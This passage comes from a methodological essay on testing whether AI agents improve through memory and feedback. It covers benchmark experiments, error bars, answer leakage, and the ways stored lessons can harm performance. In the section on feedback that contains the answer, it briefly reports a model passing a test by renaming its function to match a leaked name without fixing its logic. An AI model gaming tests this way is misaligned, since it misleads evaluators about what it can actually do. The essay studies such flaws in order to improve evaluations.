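- With the verdict, the agent learns after each conversation whether it succeeded, and writes a rule. After a success it records the actions that worked. After a failure it may record only what to avoid, since it doesn't know what would have been right.
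- With the correction, the agent also receives the full correct action sequence after each failure, and a comparison with what it actually did. The software refuses to save a rule that omits an important value from the correct solution.

| Model and feedback | Tasks solved in round 1 | Success rate over four rounds | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6 | 6.4% | 13 |
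| Mistral Large, verdict | 5 | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, correction | 9 | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 22 | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, correction | 26 | 39.7% | 62 |

For Mistral Large, the verdict added 3.9 points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2) and the correction added 10.6 (5.7 to 15.7). Sonnet 5 gained 14.9 points from the correction. Tablan and colleagues did not test Sonnet 5 with the verdict alone, because of the cost.

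The verdict mostly helped Mistral Large repeat its earlier successes. Its successes rose from 25 to 40, but the number of different tasks it solved rose only from 13 to 16. An agent learns more from a pass verdict, which means its own record contains a working solution, than from a fail verdict, which means only that something in the record was wrong.

Corrections helped agents solve tasks that they had never solved without memory. Mistral Large had 84 such tasks. It solved 22 of them at least once with corrections, but only 5 with verdicts. It never solved the other 62, although it had received the correct actions for every one of them. Sonnet 5 solved 28 of the 57 tasks it had never solved without memory. Following a correction evidently takes some skill, since the agent has to search its memory, recognise the customer's situation and carry out the actions correctly.

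Corrections also made Mistral Large's results less consistent. After solving a task in one round, it solved it again in the next 88% of the time with verdicts and 65% with corrections. This may be because corrections helped it solve harder tasks, which an agent is more likely to fail on any given attempt, rather than because it forgot corrections faster. Without any memory, it repeated a success 61% of the time, because most of its successes came from a few easy tasks.

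Since the tasks were the same in every round, the memory may simply have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues argue against this because the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time and because one model's memory helped the other. Mistral Large's success rate reached 28.9% when it used the memory Sonnet 5 had built, and Sonnet 5's reached 31.4% with Mistral Large's. But both models worked on the same 97 tasks, so stored answers would have helped either model, whichever one had built the memory.

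The first round is more informative because, by its last tasks, an agent's memory already held lessons from most of the others. If those lessons had helped with new cases, the agents with corrections should have been clearly ahead by the end of the round. They solved 9 tasks to the other agents' 6 in one comparison and 26 to 22 in another, which Tablan and colleagues treat as no real difference. They suggest that the tasks have little in common because each depends on its own rule. The results are good evidence that an agent can improve at requests that recur, which is useful to a bank, but not at unfamiliar ones. The researchers ran each version only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

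### When the feedback is unreliable

The grader in the bank experiment is always right, while real customers and reviewers make mistakes. Tablan and colleagues left such mistakes out of the study. They expect other features of their product to handle them, such as ranking memories by how trustworthy they seem. Mistakes could be especially harmful to the agent that receives only verdicts, because it is instructed to describe a failed action as "verified wrong". A mistaken verdict of failure would then produce a confident warning against something that works.

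A correct verdict can also mislead the agent if the failure was bad luck. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) created 256 simulated jobs with two tools, one clearly more reliable than the other. In a scripted run, the better tool failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson about it. A new session of the same model then saw the full record of both tools and chose one for the next run. Across 11 models, the new session chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. When the instructions for writing the lesson were revised to let the model conclude that nothing needed to change, the rate fell to 3.1%. A tester can reduce the risk by running each first-day task several times and giving feedback only on steps that the agent misses repeatedly.

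Even an accurate warning can make an agent more likely to repeat a mistake. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models became more likely to make a failed tool call again once the record contained it. They repeated the call exactly in 19% of cases. The models seemed to copy the text of the call and largely ignore the error message. The warnings in the bank experiment also contain the full text of the mistaken action, so they might have the same effect on a small model.

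### The hint experiment in Trainee-Bench

To investigate why GPT-4o did so badly on hard tasks, Fu and colleagues used hints from a person on two of them. In the advertising task, the agent reads a map of where the target customers live and selects the channels that reach the most people within a budget. In the event task, it chooses a date when everyone is free and plans a route between venues.

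| Run | Advertising hint | Score | Event hint | Score |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | None | 0.31 | None | 0.17 |
| 2 | Correct population data | 0.62 | Valid dates and all data files | 0.72 |
| 3 | Correct method only | 0.85 | Which data to use, and how | 0.72 |
| 4 | Correct data and method | 1.00 | Full strategy | 0.72 |

The method for advertising was to treat the choice as a knapsack problem:

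$$\max_{x_i \in \{0,1\}} \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i c_i x_i \le B$$

Channel $i$ costs $c_i$ and reaches $v_i$ people, $x_i$ is 1 if the agent buys the channel, and $B$ is the budget. In the third run, GPT-4o applied this method correctly to its own wrong population figures. The resulting plan was wrong but still scored 0.85, because the checkpoint score gives credit for intermediate steps.

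Fu and colleagues report that hints raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.83. (The best scores in their appendix, 1.00 and 0.72, average 0.86.) They contrast this increase with GPT-4o's gain of 0.04 on hard tasks in the two-day experiment.

These two figures aren't comparable, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much GPT-4o failed to learn. The hints applied to two selected tasks, while the +0.04 is an average over all the hard tasks in 50 scenarios. Fu and colleagues attribute the +0.04 to "multiple iterations of self-evolution", but their table shows a single step from Day 1 to Day 2. More importantly, the hints supplied data and methods for the task at hand, whereas the agent's lessons had to carry over to new names, files and figures. No lesson from Monday could have contained Tuesday's population data or the dates when colleagues were free. The person giving the hints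 also knew what a good solution required, while the agent had to work this out from a list of missed steps.

The experiment shows that there was a useful lesson to learn from the advertising task. The knapsack method alone raised the score from 0.31 to 0.85, and it would work equally well for another city. An agent that had discovered it on Monday could have done much better on Tuesday.

In event planning, by contrast, calculation errors limited GPT-4o's score. Once it had the valid dates and the files, its score stayed at 0.72 even when it received the full strategy. Better written lessons would probably not have helped either, but a saved program for calculating distances might have.

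A fairer comparison would use the hints as the expert's notes in the five-version test. The tester would write the hints for the first day's tasks and remove anything that changes overnight.

### Feedback on a step that the next task does not need

An agent may follow its feedback perfectly and gain nothing because the advice never applies, as Fu and colleagues suspect of some lessons in Trainee-Bench. A tester can check for this before drawing conclusions about the agent. Let $F$ be the set of checkpoints that an agent without memory misses on the second day, and $A$ the set that the first day's feedback addresses. The coverage of the feedback is

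$$c = \frac{|A \cap F|}{|F|}$$

If the agent without memory scores $s$ and all checkpoints have equal weight, following the feedback exactly can add at most $c\,(1-s)$, where $c$ is the coverage. With a score of 0.60 and a coverage of one quarter, the maximum gain is 0.10, so a gain of 0.08 would be close to the maximum even though it looks small. Because the missed checkpoints vary from run to run, the tester should average over several runs.

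The tester can also compare the gain on checkpoints that the feedback addresses with the gain on the others. If scores on both groups rise equally, something other than the specific advice is probably responsible. If scores on the other checkpoints fall, the lessons may be distracting the agent.

Low coverage may be common. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (Yang et al.) screened 1,889 stored page visits for information that would help answer later questions. Only 35 passed for two or more questions.

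A correct lesson can also be too narrow. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn from failed tasks without seeing any verdicts, then deleted every lesson that could not be verified by hand. In all five combinations of model, memory and environment, the remaining lessons helped somewhat more with the original tasks than the full set had. On new tasks, agents in four of the five combinations did no better than agents with no lessons, because the lessons were tied to particular steps of the original task. Adding the official verdicts helped a little with new tasks, but learning from successful runs helped considerably more. Feedback that only lists mistakes may therefore leave out the most useful kind of example.

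### Feedback that contains the next answer

Feedback has the opposite fault when it lets the agent copy. Yen and colleagues found that the tests in 15 of their 100 programming tasks called a function that the instructions never named, so a model could only guess the name or read it in the feedback. On one of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from failing to passing by renaming its function without changing the logic. Yen and colleagues removed all 15 tasks from their main coding comparisons.

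Some researchers check the feedback for leaked answers. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) masked the final answer wherever it appeared. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) combined text matching with a model that judged whether the teacher had revealed the solution, and found leaks in 0.3% of cases. Cupiał and colleagues found leaks in at most 5% of teacher messages. With ten attempts, a model can receive nine messages. If each had an independent 5% chance of a leak, 37% of full-length conversations would contain at least one ($1 - 0.95^9 \approx 0.37$).

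In a two-phase test, feedback leaks the answer if it reveals what the agent should submit on the second day. It can safely include Monday's authorisation code if Tuesday's is different, but not if the code stays the same. Searching the feedback for Monday's code would find it in both cases. A better check is to replace the code in the feedback with a plausible wrong one before the second day. If the agent then submits the wrong code, it was copying from the feedback.

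When the feedback gives a full correction, the tester needs a further check, because the agent may copy a whole procedure just as it may copy a single value. In the bank experiment, the tester could add customers who need the same policy applied to a different account or amount, so that repeating the stored actions exactly would fail. Improvement on these customers would show that the agent had learned to apply the policy, while improvement only on the original customers would show that it had remembered the correction.

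## How to read small and negative gains

Luck affects both scores, even with a fair control run and well-designed feedback. GPT-4o's overall score in Trainee-Bench fell by 0.06 after feedback, while its score on hard tasks rose by 0.04. We can't tell whether either change reflects more than luck, because Fu and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between scenarios and between runs.

### Why a difference is noisier than a score

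The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The standard error measures how far that average is likely to be from the true value, which is the average that endless testing would give. For $n$ independent scores, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the average falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value in about 95% of tests.

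Subtracting one average from another combines the errors of both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two unrelated sets of tasks:

$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

If the two days' scores have equal standard errors, their difference is about 1.4 times as noisy as either score. The difference is also much smaller than either score, so the same amount of noise matters more.

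Pairing removes part of this noise. A scenario with simple jobs tends to score well on both days, so its difficulty largely cancels when the tester subtracts one day's score from the other's. The tester calculates the change for each scenario separately and uses the standard deviation of those changes, $s_d$:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad s_d^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

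Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two days' scores. The higher it is, the more noise cancels. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no extra runs, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing as a general practice.

Pairing works better for gain than for raw change. Runs with and without memory use the same tasks, so their scores should correlate more strongly than scores from two different days.

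### The change of −0.06 over 50 scenarios

Since the actual spread is unknown, the following calculation uses invented but plausible values. Suppose the scenario scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 on each day and a correlation of 0.5. Then

$$s_d = \sqrt{0.09 + 0.09 - 0.09} = 0.30, \qquad SE = \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.042$$

and the 95% interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.14 to +0.02. On these assumptions, the true change could be a large loss or a very small improvement.

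The number of scenarios needed to detect a change $\delta$ is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size (80% power). Detecting a change of 0.04 therefore takes about 440 scenarios. With fifty scenarios, the test could reliably detect only a change of about 0.12 or more.

The assumed correlation makes a large difference:

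| Correlation between days (assumed) | Standard error | 95% interval around −0.06 | Scenarios needed to detect 0.04 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.060 | −0.18 to +0.06 | 880 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | −0.14 to +0.02 | 440 |
| 0.8 | 0.027 | −0.11 to −0.01 | 180 |

If the correlation were above about 0.74, the interval would exclude zero and GPT-4o's decline would be statistically significant. Fu and colleagues could use the scenario scores they already have to check whether it is.

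The first row roughly matches a rule of thumb for unpaired comparisons in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents. The rule is that each group needs a number of runs equal to 16 times the variance divided by the square of the difference, which is 900 here.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) followed 27 independent series of harness revisions on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The changes in score had a standard deviation of 11.92 points, so the experiment could reliably detect an average change only if it was at least about 6.5 points. Detecting half that would take four times as many series. Evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more.

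Repeating each scenario instead of writing new ones reduces only the noise from the agent's inconsistency. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The remaining noise comes from which questions the test happens to include, and only adding more questions can reduce it.

The tester also has to count scenarios, rather than tasks, as independent observations. Each of Trainee-Bench's 50 scenarios contains two to six tasks that share a day and a set of lessons, so treating every task as independent would make the standard error look too small. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

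A long run with memory is worse in this respect, because one bad early note can affect everything after it. *AdMem* (2026), which ran each of its memory conditions once, warns that ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow for such a run. It therefore calculates that its main negative result would remain significant until the variance was 4.2 times the ordinary estimate.

Such errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

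### An error bar that leaves out the baseline

Continual Learning Bench reports standard errors, but those for gain are incomplete. On the radio-monitoring task, GPT-5.4 with plain context had a total reward of 46.198 and a gain of 26.437, both with a standard error of 1.001. The two errors are identical because Asawa and colleagues ran the system five times with its history but only once without it. They then subtracted that single baseline as if it were an exact number. The error should include both parts:

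$$SE_{\text{gain}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{stateful}}^2 + SE_{\text{stateless}}^2}$$

The omission probably does little harm for radio monitoring. Subtracting gain from reward gives a stateless baseline of about 19.76 for all 12 systems. An agent without history can report only the signals in the current scan, and the systems evidently all did this about equally well.

In poker, GPT-5.4's five baselines range from 64.5 to 141.9 big blinds, depending on the harness. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain on this task, 58.5, with a reported standard error of 29.4. Its baseline, from a single run without history, was 284.5, while Sonnet 4.6's baseline was about 317 in each of the other two harnesses. If Claude Code's baseline had also been 317, its gain would have been 26. Some of the difference between harnesses may be real, but a single run can't show how much.

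The overall ranking has the same problem. Sonnet 4.6 with plain context leads Claude Code in normalised gain by 25.4% to 23.9%. Combining their published intervals gives a lead of 1.5 points, plus or minus 6.7, so Claude Code could easily have ranked first. The uncertainty would be larger still if the intervals included baseline noise.

### The older argument about change scores

Psychologists argued for decades about whether to use change scores at all. The argument concerned reliability, which is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences and not measurement error. If two tests have the same spread, the same reliability $r$ and a correlation of $\rho$, and their errors are independent, the reliability of the change between them is

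$$r_{\text{change}} = \frac{r - \rho}{1 - \rho}$$

If two good tests each have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.7, the change score between them has a reliability of only 0.33. In *How We Should Measure "Change": Or Should We?* (1970), Cronbach and Furby concluded that researchers who ask about change scores should usually frame their questions differently. In an experiment, for example, they can compare the final scores of the treated and untreated groups and use the first scores only to adjust that comparison.

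Later authors defended change scores. Overall and Woodward (1975) showed that a test can detect an average change well even when the change scores are unreliable. If every pupil improves by exactly five points, the reliability is zero because there are no real differences in improvement to measure, but the average improvement is still easy to detect. Rogosa and Willett (1983) added that change scores can be reliable when people change by different amounts, whereas the discouraging examples had mostly assumed that everyone changes by about the same amount.

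The same high correlation that makes an average change more precise can therefore make individual changes less reliable. In a two-phase test, a tester can measure one agent's average gain quite well and still be unable to tell which scenarios it learned from. Rankings of agents by gain also need caution, because the real differences between agents may be small compared with the errors. Cronbach and Furby's advice for experiments also supports the no-memory control, which compares two second-day scores instead of using the first day as a baseline.

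### Why easy tasks might fall while hard tasks rise

In Trainee-Bench, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both scored lower on easy tasks on the second day (by 0.11 and 0.12, respectively) and higher on hard ones (by 0.04 and 0.03). If both models worked through the same scenarios, any peculiarity of the second day's tasks would have affected both, so their agreement would not be an independent replication.

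If the standard error for each group were also 0.042, the fall of 0.11 on easy tasks would be 2.6 standard errors from zero, and the rise of 0.04 on hard tasks would be less than one. The real standard errors are probably larger, because each group contains only some of the tasks. The fall may need an explanation, but the rise may be chance.

A ceiling effect, where a score is too close to the maximum to rise much, could hide an improvement but can't make an average fall. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were also far from the maximum, at 0.61 and 0.40 on easy tasks.

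A floor effect is more plausible for the hard tasks. The agents scored only about 0.20 on these tasks on the first day, so harmful lessons could not lower their scores by much. Some tasks may also have been too hard for any lesson to help. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* found that in 53% of cases where a memory contained the answer, the model failed both with and without it.

Unequal room to gain and lose could produce the whole pattern even if the lessons were equally good for both groups. Suppose lessons repair a share $a$ of the checkpoints that the agent would otherwise miss and break a share $b$ of those it would otherwise pass. If $s$ is the score without lessons, the change is

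$$\Delta = a(1 - s) - b\,s$$

If $s$ is the first-day score, GPT-4o's results can be explained by lessons that repair 11% of missed checkpoints and break 25% of passed ones. Scores on easy tasks would then fall simply because those tasks have more passed checkpoints to break. To fit DeepSeek-R1's results, lessons would have to break 59% of passed checkpoints, which is hard to believe, so this explanation works only for GPT-4o.

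If Fu and colleagues had sorted the tasks by first-day score, regression to the mean could have produced much of the pattern. With GPT-4o's average of 0.42 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two days' scores, regression alone would lower the easy group's score from 0.61 to about 0.52 and raise the hard group's from 0.20 to 0.31. The actual second-day scores were 0.50 and 0.24.

They sorted the tasks by complexity instead, so regression to the mean could have affected the results only indirectly. Their analysis considered the average numbers of steps and tool calls. If those averages came from the first-day runs, a lucky short run could have made a task look easier than it was.

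GPT-4o's results in the separate single-day test make even this explanation unlikely. It scored 0.58 on easy tasks and 0.19 on hard ones, close to its first-day scores in the learning experiment. A return to those levels would explain only 0.03 of the 0.11 fall on easy tasks, and none of the rise on hard ones. The comparison is rough because the scenarios and harness were different, but the second day's score seems to be the unusual one. The remaining explanations are harder tasks on the second day, harmful lessons, and chance.

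### Failures that would have happened without memory

Selecting tasks by score distorts some studies of harmful memory. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) started with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. A model then repeatedly rewrote its notes on those puzzles, with the correct solutions available. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6% of them.

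The starting figure of 100% is misleading, because an agent that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 ten times on 33 puzzles that it had solved at least once without memory. It averaged 58.5% without memory and 38.5% with the notes from the tenth round. Measured from 100%, the loss is more than 60 points, but about two thirds of that comes from selecting puzzles the model had already solved. The remaining 20 points are still a large loss, far more than the variation between runs.

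In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent three times without memory on simulated household jobs, science experiments, retail requests and other tasks. They counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in most of those runs. When they ran it three more times, still without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved. Failures by an agent with memory are therefore evidence that memory did harm only if they exceed this rate.

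With three existing memory methods, the agent failed tasks it had solved before about as often as in these reruns, or more often. The team's own system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the record it came from so that the agent can check it. With WikiTrace, the agent failed only 4.5% of the tasks it had solved before, so a good memory can make an agent more dependable than no memory.

It is unclear how many of the remaining failures are caused by memory. Lee and colleagues had a model examine 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three original runs. It traced 52% to a lesson the agent had followed, most often a false one. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) found much less harm. Of 87 failed runs with memory on tasks where all four runs without it had succeeded, only one involved a harmful use of memory. Adding memory gained and lost about as many tasks as rerunning the agent without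 it. The two studies used different memory systems and different ways of attributing failures, so neither gives a general rate.

### How memory does real harm

Outdated information in memory can mislead an agent. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which the left and right controls swap between certain levels. In all three Opus 5 runs, the agent carried the old direction into a level where it was wrong. In two of them, it then rewrote its program so that the direction had to be chosen each time, and it found the right one within a few actions after the next swap. In the third, it only replaced the old value with the new one, and it failed again.

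Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured this harm by adding outdated records to an agent's memory in customer-support tasks. At a contamination rate of 30%, the higher of the two they tested, success fell by 0.25 for a system that combined a store of facts with a search of past conversations. This was the only loss that remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The test used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly weak model.

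Outdated experience can harm even newer or stronger models. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models after a change that made an earlier procedure wrong. Agents succeeded 46% of the time when they had done the earlier task themselves, and 88% of the time when they were given a hand-written history that included a step for checking the result. Agents with the hand-written history copied that step, and 84% checked their first change, compared with 30% of those with their own experience. A test with tidy, hand-written histories can therefore miss most of the harm.

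Over-general lessons also hurt performance. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an agent followed a stored rule that a task was complete once an object lay beside a lit lamp. The agent actually had to be holding the object, so it stopped too early on a task it could solve without memory. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found similar failures in coding agents. Some reused a practice that had worked before even where it conflicted with the new task, and stored lessons made others too confident in superficial checks.

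Repeatedly rewriting lessons makes this worse. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same experience in several forms. It scored 43.2% when a model kept rewriting the stored lessons, 64.0% when the model could add or delete lessons but not edit them, and 76.6% with the original records. Since the experience was the same, the rewriting must have caused much of the loss.

They found a similar decline in stronger agents that managed their own notes, but they exaggerated it by measuring from the peak score. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 started at 40%, peaked at 58% and ended at 48%. A peak is the highest of several noisy measurements, so later scores are likely to be lower even if the memory stays equally good. Compared with its score without memory, GPT-5.5 ended 10 points lower, while Sonnet 5 ended 8 points higher.

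A long record can also crowd the model's input with irrelevant details. *TIDE* (2026) found that keeping the history of earlier moves lowered several models' results in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid while avoiding holes. But when Zhang and colleagues padded the input to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than four points, so crowding can't explain the much larger losses in their experiments.

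Finally, an agent may put less work into a task when it has a history to read. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) examines how added context shortens a model's reasoning, using 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays as irrelevant history. Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily harmful. In a small experiment with a DeepSeek model, *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) rewrote the model's earlier reasoning in terser styles. The model's later reasoning became 25% to 37% shorter, and it still solved every task. A tester should therefore record effort and success together, and suspect harm only if both fall.

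Each of these explanations calls for a different comparison:

| Possible cause of a lower score | What to compare the run with |
|---|---|
| Luck | Repeated runs without memory on the same tasks |
| Outdated information | The same memory with the outdated entries corrected |
| An over-general lesson | The same memory without that lesson, or with the original record in its place |
| Crowded context | Irrelevant text of the same length |
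| Less effort | The same memory with an instruction to reason as thoroughly as possible |

The repeated runs without memory come first, because without them the tester doesn't know whether there is any harm to explain.

### How to word the result

A positive result should name the comparison and give the uncertainty, as in "With notes from the first day, the agent scored 0.08 higher on the same 200 tasks than without them (95% interval 0.03 to 0.13)." The interval should account for the noise in both sets of runs. "The agent learns from experience" is too broad, since the result covers one kind of experience and one kind of task.

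A null result shows only that the test did not detect a change. To show that any change is small, the tester decides before the experiment which changes would be too small to matter, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. If that limit is 0.05 in either direction, the tester can report "no meaningful change" when the whole 90% interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05, the usual standard for such a test. With the spread assumed earlier, the test would need about 310 scenarios to have an 80% chance of meeting that standard if the agent truly didn't change. If the interval extends past either limit, an accurate report of the null result is "the test did not detect a change, and it could have missed one as large as 0.12."

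A lower score on the second day doesn't show that memory caused the decline, so the two claims should be stated separately. To say that the agent scored lower, evaluators need only the two days' scores and an interval for the difference that excludes zero. To say that memory made the agent worse, they also need runs without memory on the same second-day tasks, repeated enough times to show how often the agent fails them anyway.

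GPT-4o scored 0.06 lower on the second day, but the experiment was too small to show whether its performance had changed. Under the illustrative assumptions, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.13 to +0.01, so the result doesn't establish either a change or "no meaningful change".

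## When no gain is found: inability or a poor test

Even when a precise result is close to zero, the agent may be unable to learn from experience, or the test may have given it little chance to do so. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* documents a board-game test that is a good case for telling these explanations apart, because no model improved with practice in July 2026 but several did within about five months.

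### Ten games, of which two count

Earthborne Rangers is a card-based game in which a player explores a wilderness, gets past obstacles and pursues missions. Epoch AI chose it because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it needs little of the spatial reasoning that would put models with weak vision at a disadvantage. One playthrough covers the first five days of the game's campaign and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

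Each playthrough is scored out of 21 objectives, which include completing missions, unlocking rewards and reaching notable events. The agent has to discover these objectives itself. In the standard version, it plays ten times in a row. It is told that only the last two playthroughs count and that it can use the first eight to explore. Its topline score is the better of the last two.

The agent has the full rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, so strategy is the main thing it has to learn from practice. Compaction happens several times during a single playthrough, so to keep a specific fact for later, the agent has to write it in a notes folder that it can read and edit. Unlike the trainee in Trainee-Bench, it gets no list of the steps it missed, so it must draw its own lessons.

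### Flat scores in July

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on July 1. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game up to 30 times, and only the final fifth of the playthroughs counted. Their scores stayed roughly flat and far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player had achieved. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

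The agents had plenty of room to improve, even at basic tactics. A player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the day ends when the deck runs out. Enemies and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while random play takes 3.5 and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds. These figures fit a simple formula, in which each round uses up one card in addition to the fatigue $f$:

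$$\text{rounds per day} = \frac{24}{1+f}$$

By this formula, an agent that learned to cut its fatigue by a third, from 2.1 to 1.4, would get ten rounds a day, or about 30% more time to pursue objectives. None of the three models learned to do this.

The models also explored little. The main choices in building a deck give 32 combinations, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet each model used its most common combination for 50% to 100% of its practice decks. An agent that tried eight different combinations at random would have a 93% chance of including at least one of the best eight, though it would still have to recognise a good deck after a single game. Newer models didn't explore more, and GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended practice playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

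An agent that never tries a second deck can't learn which deck is better, however good it is at drawing lessons. The flat scores could therefore reflect a reluctance to explore, an inability to learn from exploring, or both. Telling the agent to use a different deck in every practice game would help separate these explanations. If its scores then rose, it could learn but hadn't chosen to explore. An employer who gives no such instruction would see flat results either way, but anyone judging what the model could do with better instructions needs to know which failing is responsible.

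### An answer key that was too vague

Epoch AI also tested whether better notes would help by giving the agents a strategy guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The agents achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives than in ordinary ten-game runs, which Epoch AI considered a modest effect given that the guide was essentially an answer key.

The weak effect of expert notes in July was partly due to the guide. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow in order, and it reports a larger improvement. The agents could evidently use good advice when it was specific enough, so the July test underestimated how much useful notes could help. Its result therefore doesn't establish that an agent has little to gain from writing excellent notes of its own, or that the main obstacle is how it plays.

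### The ablated learning score

In late July, Epoch AI added a more careful measure of improvement, the ablated learning score. ("Ablated" means that the tester has removed something, in this case the practice.) One agent plays the full run of ten games. Another starts fresh and gets only two games, with instructions to score as high as possible immediately. If $S_9$ and $S_{10}$ are the last two scores of the full run, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the scores of the short run, the learning score is

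$$L = \max(S_9, S_{10}) - \max(A_1, A_2)$$

Comparing the first and last games of a single run would be simpler but misleading, because an agent told that its early games don't count may use them for experiments. Suppose it scores 5 and 4 in its first two games while trying out unusual decks, then 9 and 8 in its last two. Its average rises by four objectives, but if a fresh agent that plays for the highest score from the start gets 8 and 7, practice has added only one.

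The agent keeps its notes during the short run and can use what it learned in the first game during the second, so this run isn't a stateless control. The learning score therefore measures what eight more games add, and an agent that learned everything useful in its first game would score zero.

Taking the better of two games also gives erratic agents higher scores. For normally distributed scores, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. If practice left an agent's average at 8 objectives but doubled its standard deviation from 2 to 4, its learning score would be about 1.1. Reporting the average of the two games as well would show that the agent's average had not improved.

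The new measure did not overturn the July finding. At first, the models' learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero. Longer practice didn't change this. Epoch AI ran 18-game versions for about two months, then dropped them because they were expensive and consistently showed no effect.

### Why the human gains may be too large

Between July 15 and August 15, 2026, Epoch AI had people play the same version of the game through a text interface. It recruited 15 participants with varying experience from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives and another 25% for reaching 15. Two dropped out, and the results exclude them. The best participant achieved all 21 objectives.

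A tester can't erase a person's memory and start again, so Epoch AI measured human learning within a single run. It took the better of each person's two scored games and subtracted the better of their first two. The short run avoids this comparison for agents. The participants knew that their first games wouldn't count, and any who experimented in them would seem to have learned more than they did. Epoch AI acknowledges this but reports, after reviewing the transcripts, that people made an earnest effort from the start. It also expects that beginners would have scored low anyway, because the game is hard to learn.

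Other differences could matter too. If the two people who dropped out were learning slowly, leaving them out raises the average human gain. Participants could also stop early by declaring that their next two games would count, so they could wait until they felt ready, while an agent's scored games come at a fixed point. People who already knew the game had less left to learn, which could lower the average human gain.

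Applying the human measure to the agents' full runs would make the two figures comparable, although both might then be too high. It would be better, but more expensive, to tell a second, randomly chosen group of people that their first two games count. Their scores would serve the same purpose as the agents' short run.

### The charge of under-elicitation

Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, reviewed EBR-bench at the end of July under a contract with Epoch AI. It found the game "extremely well constructed" but thought that the test weakened itself "through under-eliciting". Under-elicitation means that a test's instructions, tools or harness keep a model from showing an ability it has. The auditors had five main suggestions:

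| Suggestion | Reply |
|---|---|
| Run the test without notes or without compaction, to see what each contributes | Adopted in part: the two-game runs greatly reduce both, but an agent can't practicably play without either |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly, since they left contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes in them | Declined: keeping good notes is part of what the test should measure |
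| Allow many more playthroughs | Declined after the 18-game runs, which had little effect |
| Warn agents before compaction, and schedule it between games | Declined: coping with compaction is also part of the test |
| Use one compaction method for every model | Declined: users are likely to run each model with its developer's own method |

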